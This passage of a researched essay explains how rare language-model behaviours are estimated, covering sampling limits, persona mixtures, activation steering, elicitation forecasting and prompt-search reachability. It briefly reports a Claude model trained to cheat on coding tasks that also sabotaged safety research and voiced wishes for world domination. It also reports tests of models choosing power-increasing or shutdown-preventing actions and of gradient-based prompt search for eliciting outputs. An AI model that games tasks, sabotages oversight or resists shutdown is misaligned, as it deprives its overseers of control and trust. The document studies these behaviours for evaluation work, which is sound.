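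At a rate of 2⁻¹⁰, 1,024 samples contain one hit on average but have a 37 percent chance of containing none. A 95 percent chance of at least one hit requires about 3,070 samples. Estimating the rate with a relative standard error of 10 percent requires about 100 hits, or around 102,000 samples. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough to measure how spread out the common meanings were. At this rate, 20 samples would include a captain only 2 percent of the time.

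*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes the limit of estimating a rate by sampling. With n samples, the estimate for a rate far below 1/n is almost always exactly zero, so it can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. If there are no hits, we can still say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

The classifier also makes errors. Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model, trained to recognize implication, makes this judgment. They checked the model against 300 hand-labeled answers, and it was correct 92.7 percent of the time on one question set and 95.5 percent on the other. That is accurate enough for grouping common answers, but a similar error rate would ruin an estimate of a rare behavior. If a classifier wrongly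 labeled one in 200 neutral answers as a captain's, the measured rate would be about 0.6 percent, six times the true rate. Missing one captain in ten would lower the estimate by only a tenth. False alarms are also easier to correct, because this classifier would flag only about 600 of 102,000 samples, few enough for a person to read.

When the behavior is too rare for plain sampling, other methods can direct more samples toward it and correct for the resulting bias. Weighted ensemble sampling, for example, runs many partial outputs in parallel, copies those that seem to be heading toward the rare event, and reduces their weights to compensate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) tests the method on an event whose rate plain sampling had put at 9.06 × 10⁻⁵. Ten versions, which differed in how they measured progress toward the event, gave average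 estimates between 11 and 45 percent away from that figure. Some versions were much less stable than these averages suggest, including one that averaged 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ with a spread twice that size. This accuracy is enough to distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million, but not to detect small differences.

It can also be unclear what a behavior's rate is measured over. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between studies that sample many answers to one query and studies that examine the model's response to each of many inputs. A behavior could appear in 1 of every 1,000 answers to each question, or in every answer to 1 of every 1,000 questions. The average rate is the same, but in the second case a user who finds one of those questions can get the behavior every time.

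### Several tokenizations of one string

Even a single string's probability is split across the different ways to tokenize it. Llama 2's tokenizer divides the word "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but the model can also generate "Tok", "en" and "s", which produces the same text. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, counted 52 ways to tokenize this word and more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to tokenize their paper's abstract. People normally calculate the likelihood of only the tokenizer's default tokenization. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) argued that the sum over all tokenizations better represents what the model can do.

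Geh and colleagues proved that computing this sum exactly is intractable in general, but researchers can estimate it by sampling tokenizations and reweighting them. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues did this for two base models, GPT-2 and BLOOM, in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023). Including the other tokenizations usually lowered a text's surprisal by less than 0.5 percent. The largest reduction was 2 percent, for GPT-2 on transcripts of speeches. The default tokenization dominates because the models were trained on almost nothing else. Some rare words are exceptions. For "Hypnopaturist", Geh and colleagues found 99.5 percent of the probability on a nonstandard tokenization and 0.04 percent on the default.

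For an answer with a surprisal of 400 bits, a correction of 0.5 percent is 2 bits and one of 2 percent is 8 bits. This could matter when comparing two exact strings, but it is small next to the 400 bits that come from the many different answers. Sampling accounts for the correction automatically, because the classifier's output depends on the finished text, not on how the model assembled it.

### Who decides which outputs count

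Adding up probabilities by meaning assumes that different strings can have the same meaning. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare language models across languages, objects that paraphrases are rarely equivalent. "Do you know how to play chess?" is about knowledge of the rules, while "Can you play chess?" might also be about whether there is a board at hand or whether this is a suitable moment. Even "I threw the box to John" and "I threw John the box" may differ slightly in meaning. On this view, a model that gives two paraphrases different probabilities isn't necessarily splitting the probability of one meaning between them, since the sentences carry different information.

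Taken strictly, the objection would leave hardly any probabilities to add up. Kuhn and colleagues avoid this by judging equivalence in context, so "Paris" counts as the same answer as "The capital of France is Paris" when somebody has asked for the capital of France. Measuring a behavior doesn't require equivalence, only a rule for which outputs count. But somebody has to choose the rule, and the rate depends on that choice. Similarly, rewriting a target to remove irrelevant wording requires somebody to decide what is irrelevant.

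In the captain example, the measured rate depends heavily on which answers the reader counts. A strict reader who accepts only one in eight of the captain's answers, perhaps because the rest could come from any sailor, lowers the rate from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻¹³. A lenient reader might count every answer that contains a nautical phrase. If one neutral answer in 50 contains something like "all hands on deck", the rate rises to about 2.1 percent, or 5.6 bits. The two readers' rates differ by more than 7 bits, a factor of about 170, for the same model and prompt. Loosening the rule changes the rate more than tightening it here because neutral answers are so common that even a small share of them outnumbers all the captain's answers.

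Fixing the rule in advance, as Dixon does, prevents an evaluator from adjusting it to get a desired result and lets others repeat the measurement, but it can't settle which reader is right about captains. A difference of a few bits between two published behavior rates may therefore come from different rules rather than different models, although no plausible rule would bring the rate anywhere near the 2⁻⁴¹⁰ of a single answer.

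## How the preceding context changes what is likely

The remaining 10 of the captain's 410 bits are there because nothing in the context suggests that a captain is about to speak. They do not grow with the length of the answer, and adding one line of text to the context can remove them.

### A base model as a mixture of speakers

Suppose that a base model generates text as if it first drew a persona z with probability w(z) and then wrote the whole answer in that persona's voice. The probability of an answer y is then a weighted sum,

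P(y) = Σ w(z) × P(y | z), over all personas z,

where w(z) is the persona's prior weight and P(y | z) is the probability of the answer in that persona's voice. (All of these probabilities also depend on the preceding text, which the formula omits.)

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term: P(y) ≥ w(z) × P(y | z). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

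log₂ P(y | z) − log₂ P(y) ≤ −log₂ w(z).

The left side is the answer's extra surprisal because the context doesn't identify the speaker. For the captain, the right side is 10 bits. This limit applies to every answer, whether it has 20 tokens or 20,000.

The extra surprisal stops growing because the first words of an answer reveal who is speaking. Suppose every token of a captain's answer is twice as probable in the captain's voice as in the neutral one. The table shows what happens as the answer gets longer.

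| Tokens so far | Weight on the captain | Extra surprisal so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 5 | 3% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 50% | 9.0 |
| 15 | 97% | 9.96 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 10.0 |
| 200 | practically 100% | 10.0 |

After 20 tokens, the model's predictions are almost the same as if the prompt had named the captain.

The average of the extra surprisal over answers in the persona's voice is the KL divergence from the persona to the base model, so this divergence is also at most −log₂ w(z). If a prompt makes the captain practically certain, the prompted answers diverge from the unprompted ones by at most 10 bits in total. A weaker prompt might only shift the weights from w to w′. The divergence is then at most

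Σ w′(z) × log₂ [w′(z) / w(z)], over all personas z.

For a prompt that raises the captain's weight to 90 percent, this comes to 8.5 bits. (Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty on the same kind of divergence.)

The divergence depends on the direction of the comparison. If neutral tokens are also twice as probable in the neutral voice as in the captain's, the divergence from the neutral voice to the captain's is 200 bits for a 200-token answer, and it keeps growing as the answer gets longer. It has a limit only if the prompt leaves the neutral voice some weight. If that weight is one in 1,000, the limit is again about 10 bits.

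The divergence has no such limit for a behavior that none of the model's personas covers. Suppose the answers are in a newly invented dialect, and each token has half a bit more surprisal under every persona than under the dialect's own statistics. The extra surprisal is then 100 bits for 200 tokens and 1,000 bits for 2,000. Changing the weights of the personas can't remove it, because none of them uses the dialect. In principle, measuring the divergence at several lengths would therefore help distinguish a rare behavior from an unfamiliar one, because it should level off if the behavior is rare and keep rising if it is unfamiliar.

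Any probability distribution can be split in this way, so the formula alone doesn't tell us how language models work. We can always divide the outputs into those that show a behavior and those that don't, and treat the two groups as the components. The weight of the first group is then the behavior rate p(S), and the KL divergence from that group to all outputs is exactly −log₂ p(S). The substantive assumption is that a model's text comes from speakers or kinds of text that stay consistent over long passages, and that a suitable context can select them.

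### What one line of context can remove

If a model infers the speaker as the mixture suggests, a context x changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

w(z | x) = w(z) × P(x | z) / P(x).

It is easier to follow in terms of odds, the ratio of a persona's weight to the weight of everything else. The log odds after the context equal the log odds before it plus the evidence, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the context is with that persona than without it. The captain starts at −10 bits. A context that is about 1,000 times more probable with a captain brings the odds to even, and another 6.6 bits of evidence raise the captain's weight to 99 percent. A line such as "The captain lowered his telescope and replied:" can easily supply this much, since it almost never comes before a neutral reference answer. (The line has a surprisal of its own, which this calculation leaves aside.)

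With that line, the behavior rate rises from 0.1 percent to nearly 100 percent, but the surprisal of a particular captain's answer falls from 410 to 400 bits. Someone who looked only at this 2.4 percent drop in surprisal might conclude that the prompt had little effect.

The other 400 bits remain because the line identifies the speaker but not which of the 2⁴⁰⁰ typical answers will follow. A prompt that also included an introduction to a story about a storm off Cape Horn would remove some of those bits. This would make the example more probable but would hardly change how often a captain speaks, since that rate is already close to its maximum.

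### Combining examples and steering

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested whether models update the weight of a persona in roughly this way. They chose five personas that the models rarely adopt without prompting. Three have the traits of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism respectively, one subscribes to moral nihilism, and one believes that life has no meaning. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the main experiments and ran further tests on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. All four are post-trained models, and post-training tends to suppress traits like these, so the prior weights may be quite different in their base models.

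Each test question asks whether the model would say a given statement, and the answer is "Yes" or "No". "Yes" matches the persona for only half of the statements, so a model can't score well by always agreeing. Before the test question, the prompt contains 0 to 128 other questions with answers that match the persona. Since the final answer is a single word, its probability is the behavior rate.

The study also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's activations while it processes text. Bigelow and colleagues computed the vector by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting sets of inputs and subtracting one average from the other. They then multiplied the vector by a number m. A larger m makes the steering stronger, and a negative m pushes the model away from the persona.

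Their formula for the odds o of the persona combines both kinds of intervention:

log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, γ sets how much evidence the examples provide, and α sets how quickly additional examples become less informative. The constant a converts steering strength into log odds. Steering adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt contains, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret it as a change in the prior and the examples as evidence. The predicted behavior rate is o/(1 + o), which follows an S-shaped curve as the log odds rise.

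Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover, the number of examples at which the persona becomes as probable as everything else:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

This example uses invented numbers and base-2 logarithms. If the persona starts at −10 bits and each example adds one bit, the crossover comes at 10 examples. With α = 0.5, the evidence grows only as the square root of the number of examples, and the crossover moves to 100. Steering worth 3 bits would lower it to 49. Without steering, the first 25 examples provide half of the necessary evidence, but the behavior rate is still only about 3 percent. Most of the visible change comes later, so a model can seem unresponsive even though the odds have already shifted a great deal.

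For each model and persona, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to 725 average rates, covering 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths. They checked the formula by predicting the rates at steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.97 for Gemma and 0.98 for the small Llama model, Qwen and Llama-3.1-70B. For the crossovers, the correlation was 0.97 for the small Llama model and Gemma, and 0.91 for Qwen. Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more.

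The formula also worked outside these five personas. For a set of traits that the models express more readily, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87. It was 0.96 for a task with no persona, in which the examples consistently swapped the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for financial news. In that task, the model needed many more examples before it adopted the new labels.

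These high correlations are weaker evidence for Bayes' rule than they may seem. Many other explanations would also predict an S-shaped curve, and four adjustable constants can fit a wide range of such curves. The held-out data also had the same personas and numbers of examples as the rest, so it mainly tested how well the formula fills in results for missing steering strengths.

The number of examples a persona requires depends on more than its prior weight. Narcissism had a later crossover than the other personas in the small Llama model and responded less to mild steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the examples for this trait may provide a weaker signal. Two personas with the same prior weight can therefore require different numbers of examples if one is easier to recognize than the other.

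### Where models depart from Bayesian updating

If the examples are independent once the persona is known, then under Bayes' rule each should add the same amount of evidence on average. Bigelow and colleagues had to include the discount α because the models' behavior changed more slowly than that. Some discounting could be reasonable, since many of the statements express the same trait in slightly different words, and a near-repeat adds little new information. But they derive the discount from earlier observations of how models learn from long prompts, and they don't establish how much an ideal reasoner would discount.

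The formula also describes averages over 100 randomly chosen contexts better than it describes individual ones. It fails under very strong steering, where the rate drifts toward 50 percent, the same as guessing, even after a very long list of examples. In another post-trained model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect at all. Researchers have also used automated search to find near-nonsense prompts that change a model's answers, even though such prompts are hardly evidence about who is speaking.

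Nobody can calculate the exact Bayesian answer for a large language model, because nobody knows the true distribution of speakers in its training text. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, avoided this problem by training small models on data they generated themselves. In the simplest experiment, each sequence records the rolls of one of three biased dice, and the model must predict the next roll. To do this well, it has to infer which die is in use from the earlier rolls.

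Yan and colleagues looked for this inference in the network's activations. For each die, they found a task vector, the direction in which the activations shift once the model has seen many rolls of that die. Partway through a sequence, the activations were close to a weighted average of the three vectors, and the weights closely followed the exact probabilities from Bayes' rule. When Yan and colleagues replaced the weights with random ones, the predictions moved toward the corresponding mixture of dice, and their KL divergence from that mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03. They found similar results for two other kinds of data.

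This changed when the training data contained many more tasks. In a second set of experiments, three main tasks made up 90 percent of the data, and a growing number of rare tasks shared the rest. With enough rare tasks and enough training, the models relied less on recognizing familiar tasks and more on statistics of the context, such as how often each face of the die had come up. They could then handle dice that had never appeared in training. Such a model may still be doing Bayesian inference, but as if its prior covered every possible die instead of only those in its training data.

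The two ways of predicting depend on largely separate parts of the activations. Removing the part that contains the task vectors eliminated most or all of the benefit of context for the main tasks, but at most 13 percent of the benefit for new tasks. Removing the other part eliminated 85 to nearly 100 percent of the benefit for new tasks, but at most 4 percent for the main tasks.

A fixed list of personas is therefore too narrow a description, at least for these small models. A language model might learn some of the invented dialect's patterns from the preceding text, which would reduce the extra half bit per token. The extra surprisal of an unfamiliar behavior may grow steadily with length, but it does not have to.

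Yan and colleagues also tested 12 larger pretrained language models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on simple word tasks such as translating English words into French or giving their opposites. In 11 of them, the activations moved toward the correct task's vector as the prompt included more examples. Unnatural variants of the same tasks produced activations that lay mostly outside the directions of the task vectors, much as unfamiliar dice had.

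Yan and colleagues tested personas with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model. The prompt listed up to 128 statements by one of three personas and then introduced another statement by the same speaker. The weight on the correct persona rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. It starts at one third because the prompts are identical when they contain no statements and the three weights must add up to one, so the starting value doesn't measure how rare the persona is among all the speakers the model can imitate. The rise is consistent with the idea that context shifts weight between personas, but they call this evidence qualitative because they had no exact answer to compare it with.

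### From base models to assistants

The mixture describes how a base model responds to context. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, published in February 2026, applies a similar idea to the assistants that developers make from base models. A base model can already act as a rudimentary assistant by continuing the assistant's side of a document laid out as a dialogue. To predict this text, it has to simulate a character, which Anthropic calls the Assistant. The paper's core claim is that post-training makes this character more knowledgeable and helpful without fundamentally changing it, and that the changes stay roughly within the range of personas learned in pretraining.

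Anthropic uses this theory to explain why a version of Claude that it had trained to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Each example of cheating is evidence for the personas in the mixture who would cheat, and some of them are malicious in other ways. The broader misbehavior disappeared when the training prompts included a request to cheat. A cooperative assistant would also cheat if asked, so cheating was no longer much evidence of malice.

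This account makes sense of the result, but the theory doesn't predict which persona a set of examples will favor. Cheating might equally suggest someone lazy or someone joking. Without an independent way to measure the weights, it is easy to find a persona that fits the outcome after seeing it.

Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but it has two main doubts. One is whether the theory is complete, since post-training might also give a system goals beyond producing plausible text, or a form of agency that does not belong to any persona. The other is whether the theory will still hold as post-training expands, which it did substantially in 2025. One published criticism is that extensive reinforcement learning may gradually distort the Assistant instead of selecting a different existing persona. If training did create a character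 with almost no prior weight in the base model, the limit of −log₂ w(z) would no longer be useful, and the divergence from the base model could grow with every token.

### Why an average over contexts misleads

The weights depend on the context, so a behavior's rate can vary enormously between prompts. Suppose the captain's log odds are normally distributed across questions, with a mean of −20 bits and a standard deviation of 4 bits. For the median question, a captain answers about once in a million attempts. The average rate is about 47 times higher, roughly one in 22,000, and half of that average comes from the 0.3 percent of questions most favorable to the captain. A random set of 100 test questions has about a three-in-four chance of including none of these.

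Averaging the surprisals instead of the rates hides the favorable questions even more. In this example, the mean surprisal is about 20 bits, the same as for the median question, while the average rate corresponds to 14.5 bits. Neither figure describes the best available prompt, which is the one that matters to someone trying to elicit the behavior.

Jones and colleagues studied how the highest probabilities of eliciting a behavior grow with the number of queries. They had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances and measured how probable a specific harmful answer was after each one. The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They tried to forecast the highest probability in a large sample of queries from a much smaller sample.

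Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p does. It then takes the ten highest scores in the small sample and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it. Extending this line predicts the highest score in a larger set of queries. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small observations. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard distributions, and the straight line is appropriate for one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

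The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the surprisal of the best query by the same factor. For instance, if the best of 100 queries has a surprisal of 20 bits and the best of 1,000 has 10 bits, the forecast would be 5 bits for 10,000 queries and 2.5 bits for 100,000. Between 100 and 100,000 queries, the highest probability would rise from about one in a million to 18 percent, even though the typical query would be no more likely to elicit the answer.

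Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders) for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to the scores of all the queries. Their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. Forecasts that are too low matter for safety because they give false reassurance, and theirs were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

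These results concern the probability of one exact answer. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model, Jones and colleagues instead sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword anywhere in the text. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and in 75 percent of cases they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. These probabilities were much higher and had less room to vary by orders of magnitude, so the smaller error doesn't necessarily mean that the method works better on whole behaviors.

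The method also worked when the contexts assigned the model different roles. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities. They asked it to choose between two actions, one of which might increase its power or prevent a shutdown. The method's forecasts of the undesirable action's highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

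A behavior can also become likely overall without any single query that elicits it reliably. If a model answers n queries once each, the probability that at least one answer shows the behavior is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities. With 100,000 queries at one in 100,000 each, this comes to 63 percent. Jones and colleagues found such cases in their own data, where the overall risk was high although every individual probability was low.

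All of these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Someone deliberately looking for a behavior will instead adapt each prompt to the results of the last one. Jones and colleagues point out that a systematic search for prompts can turn up cases too rare to occur in ordinary use, but it can also miss a behavior if it covers the wrong prompts. A forecast from random queries is therefore a better guide to how often a behavior will appear by chance than to how easily someone could find a prompt for it.

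## Experiments that compare likelihood with response to prompting

If likelihood measured reachability, improbable outputs would need longer or more carefully chosen prompts than probable ones. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues tested this most directly in *What's the Magic Word?* (2023). They picked individual tokens, including some of the least likely in the vocabulary, and searched for short prompts that would make each one the model's top choice.

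### Steering a single token

Bhargava and colleagues borrow their definitions from control theory. They take a fixed piece of text x₀ and place a prompt u in front of it. The reachable output set for prompts of at most k tokens is

R^k(x₀) = {y : for some prompt u of at most k tokens, the model continues u + x₀ with y}.

The model always emits its most probable next token, and the output has to follow x₀ immediately. The definition rules out the trivial solution in which the prompt's author writes the output right after x₀. For a whole dataset of texts and targets, a model is k-ε controllable if at most a share ε of the targets lie outside the reachable set.

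They tested three base models, Llama-7b, Falcon-7b and Falcon-40b, on openings taken from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each target token, they searched for prompts of increasing length and stopped at the first success. They used a greedy search for prompts of up to three tokens, and greedy coordinate gradient for prompts of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens. Greedy coordinate gradient repeatedly swaps tokens in the prompt, using the model's gradients to choose promising swaps.

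In the first experiment, the target was the token that came next in the article. With at most ten prompt tokens, the search succeeded for more than 97 percent of 5,000 openings in all three models. The second experiment used 25 openings, and the targets were the 75 tokens to which the model assigned the highest probabilities. At least 85 percent were reachable in every model, and 89 percent in Falcon-7b.

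The third experiment drew targets evenly from the whole ranking of tokens by likelihood. Some tokens from the very bottom became the model's top choice with four prompt tokens or fewer. Among the targets that the search reached, unlikely tokens needed about as many prompt tokens as likely ones. But in Falcon-7b the search reached only 46 percent of the targets.

The third experiment therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its most striking cases suggest. The 75 likeliest tokens make up about 0.1 percent of Falcon's vocabulary, so nearly all its targets were less likely than any in the second experiment. The success rate fell from 89 percent in the second experiment to 46 percent in the third, so likelihood helped predict whether the search would find a prompt, but not how long a successful prompt would be. Bhargava and colleagues emphasize that a low likelihood did not rule out success.

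A failed search doesn't prove that a token is unreachable, because a better search might find a prompt, so the successes give only a lower limit on the reachable set, as the survey *When control meets large language models* also notes. Bhargava and colleagues derived an upper limit for a single self-attention layer, the part of the network that combines information from different positions in the text. They split the layer's output without a prompt into a part that points toward the desired output and a part at right angles to that. If the second part is larger than k times a certain constant at any position, no prompt of k tokens can cancel it and produce the desired output. The constant depends on the layer's weights, the existing text and the maximum size of the prompt's token vectors. This limit doesn't show which outputs are unreachable for a complete model, which has many such layers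 with other components between them.

Reaching a token in this sense is also easier than making a model show a behavior reliably. The most likely of 65,536 tokens may have a probability of only a few percent, and sampling would then rarely produce it. The definition allows the prompt to contain the target token, so some successes could come from repetition.

The main limitation is that every target is a single token. There are about 2¹⁶⁰ ten-token prompts, and a model that always picks the most likely next token gives one output for each, so these prompts cannot produce most of the 2⁴⁰⁰ typical answers in the captain's voice. But getting the model to speak as a captain requires only one of those answers. The experiment shows that a few words can greatly change the probability of the next token, but not how far this holds for behaviors that extend over a whole answer.

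### Steering whole responses

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with newer models. The closest later work is *GenCtrl*, which replaces the exact output with a measured property of the whole response, such as its length or formality. Its method draws prompts from a chosen distribution, runs the model and records which values of the property appear. To find every value that has a probability of at least p, with confidence 1 − δ, the number of samples m must satisfy

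m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)),

where N is the number of possible values or bins. With ten bins and both p and δ at 0.05, this comes to 104 samples.

The study found that models were seldom fully controllable even on simple tasks, and it describes controllability as "surprisingly fragile". But it sampled prompts, whereas Bhargava and colleagues searched for the best one. If only one prompt in a million produces a very formal answer, sampling will almost certainly miss that prompt, while a search might find it. The results are therefore better evidence that ordinary prompts often fail than that no prompt would work.

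Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, tested explicit requests for rare behaviors. They studied how AI agents, models that can use tools such as web search, carry out everyday tasks. Their taxonomy has 23 aspects of behavior, each with several possible labels. One aspect is whether the agent asks the user questions before its first answer, after it, both times or never.

Song and colleagues tested two post-trained models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B. For each aspect, they found the label that a model showed least often on 86 tasks, then instructed the model to adopt that behavior. The table shows how often the requested behavior appeared, in percent, for the six aspects they highlight.

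| Aspect of behavior | 31B, no request | 31B, with request | 12B, no request | 12B, with request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of decorative symbols | 16.5 | 98.4 | 3.2 | 96.5 |
| Guidance on next steps | 0.3 | 45.0 | 0.5 | 22.9 |
| Timing of web searches | 4.3 | 37.2 | 4.7 | 28.3 |
| Handling of missing information | 1.6 | 11.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Visibility of sources | 4.1 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Narration of the work | 0.6 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 17.4 |
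| Average of all 23 | 3.6 | 23.0 | 3.3 | 21.5 |

These behavior rates were measured on sampled outputs, so the length and exact wording of the answers don't distort them. Even so, the initial rate was a poor guide to the effect of the request. In the 31B model, the requested form of guidance on next steps was initially more than ten times rarer than citing sources throughout the answer. Yet the instruction lowered the surprisal of giving that guidance by about 7 bits, and that of citing sources by only 0.7.

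The size of the change was much more consistent between the two models, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 22 aspects for which both received the same instruction. Some behaviors therefore seem easier to request than others, at least within this model family. The lowest rates are uncertain because the labels came from another language model, which agreed with the majority of human raters in 84 percent of test cases. Each behavior also had only one instruction, so a different wording might have worked better.

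### Scoring a description of the behavior

Song and colleagues also tested whether they could use likelihood to predict a model's habits without running it on tasks. They asked four post-trained models, GPT-OSS 120B and three versions of Gemma 4, one question about each aspect of their behavior, without listing any options in the prompt. They then calculated the mean log-probability per token of each label's written definition as the answer, and took the highest-scoring definition as the prediction.

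The prediction from likelihood scores matched the model's most common behavior in 28.3 percent of cases. When the same models instead chose from a list of the definitions, which amounts to a self-report, their most frequent choice matched in 45.7 percent. Random choices matched in 33.3 percent of cases across a larger group of 14 models, so the likelihood scores were no better than guessing.

On another measure, the order reverses and likelihood does better than the self-reports. Song and colleagues converted the scores into probabilities for all the labels and compared them with how often the model showed each behavior. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, likelihood scored 0.492 and the self-reports 0.434. They attribute this partly to the self-reports being too concentrated on one answer, while the likelihood scores were more spread out, like the models' actual behavior. But random choices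 scored 0.581 for the larger group, so likelihood didn't do well on this measure either.

The length of the definitions had a large effect, since the total and mean log-probability gave the same prediction for only 30.4 percent of the aspects. More basically, the probe measures the likelihood of a sentence about a behavior, not of the behavior itself. A model might often search the web and still give a low probability to a sentence that says so in the researchers' words. The result is good evidence against using such descriptions as a shortcut, but it doesn't test whether the likelihood of the behavior predicts anything. It also comes from post-trained models, whose answers to questions about themselves may reflect their training as assistants.

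### When the right answer is an improbable string

Some outputs remain unlikely even when the prompt clearly asks for them. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, studied three tasks that each have one correct answer:

- counting the letters in a list of identical letters
- decoding a word in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet
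- forming an acronym from the first letters of several words.

The experiments used the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. McCoy and others had earlier found that language models do better on tasks like these when the correct answer is a common string.

Llama 3 showed the same pattern. In the counting task, its accuracy was high for some common numbers, such as multiples of ten, but zero for most other lengths. It never gave most numbers as an answer. In one cipher problem, the prompt contained an explanation of the code, a worked example and an instruction to decode "jogjefm" one letter at a time. The model correctly listed the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then wrote "infield" instead of "infidel". The mistake began with the first token, where the model produced "in" instead of the less probable "inf".

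Zhang and colleagues suggest that these errors may come from something like Bayesian inference, with the model weighing the evidence in the prompt against how common each answer is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "in" starts 6 bits ahead of "inf", and the encoded letters favor "inf" by 5 bits. The wrong token, "in", is still twice as probable as the right one. A model that processed the letters perfectly would have overwhelming evidence for "inf", since only one word fits the code. A low prior probability therefore reduces accuracy most when the model can only partly work out the answer.

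They tried several ways to improve the results. The simplest was to add "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, with slightly different wording for the cipher. They also fine-tuned either the whole network or a single layer on 2,000 to 8,000 examples. No answer in the test set appeared in the training set, so the model could not succeed by memorizing answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

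| Method | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 11.5 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Added instruction | 49.2 | 34.5 | 46.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 37.5 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Fine-tuning the best single layer | 72.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 |

The added instruction contains no information about the answers, so the gains in counting and acronyms suggest that the model could already solve many of these problems. The instruction barely helped with the cipher, and accuracy stayed below 50 percent on all three tasks. Two attempts to steer the model's activations did not solve the problem either. The first strengthened the influence of the prompt relative to stored knowledge, and reached 9.5 percent on counting and 3.9 percent on acronyms. The second removed a direction associated with how common each token is, and reached 19.8 percent on counting and 6.7 percent on acronyms.

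Fine-tuning worked much better, but this is weaker evidence that the model already had the ability. Keeping the test answers out of the training data prevents memorization, but the model could still have learned the procedure from thousands of examples. Zhang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning helped less with multiplying three-digit numbers and writing a given number of letters, two tasks where common answers should matter little. This fits their explanation, though those tasks may also be harder to teach.

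Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and these error rates may not apply to newer ones. But the experiment shows that likelihood can indicate how reachable a behavior is. When a task has a single correct answer and the prompt already asks for it clearly, the answer's low probability can't be explained by length, alternative wordings or a missing request.

### Asking a question or reading the probabilities

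Failure to respond to a prompt can also be misleading. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways to test what a model has learned about English. The direct method compares the probabilities of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The prompting method asks the model which sentence is better and compares the probabilities of the possible replies.

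Hu and Levy ran four experiments on six models, most of them post-trained. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words, judge a single sentence, and compare two sentences. Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave better results than prompting. The two methods agreed less as the task or the wording of the prompt moved further from next-word prediction. They conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

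*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to the base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT. The models had to identify the more plausible of two sentences, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". In pairs like this one, where two people swap roles, the more plausible sentence had the higher probability in 71 to 82 percent of cases. In pairs where a person and an object swap roles, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the figure was 93 to 97 percent.

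Direct questions gave much less consistent results. Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any of the four main prompts. Mistral did better, and its results on the pairs with two people include an exception to the general pattern:

| Method | Base Mistral | Instruction-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing sentence probabilities | 82% | 73% |
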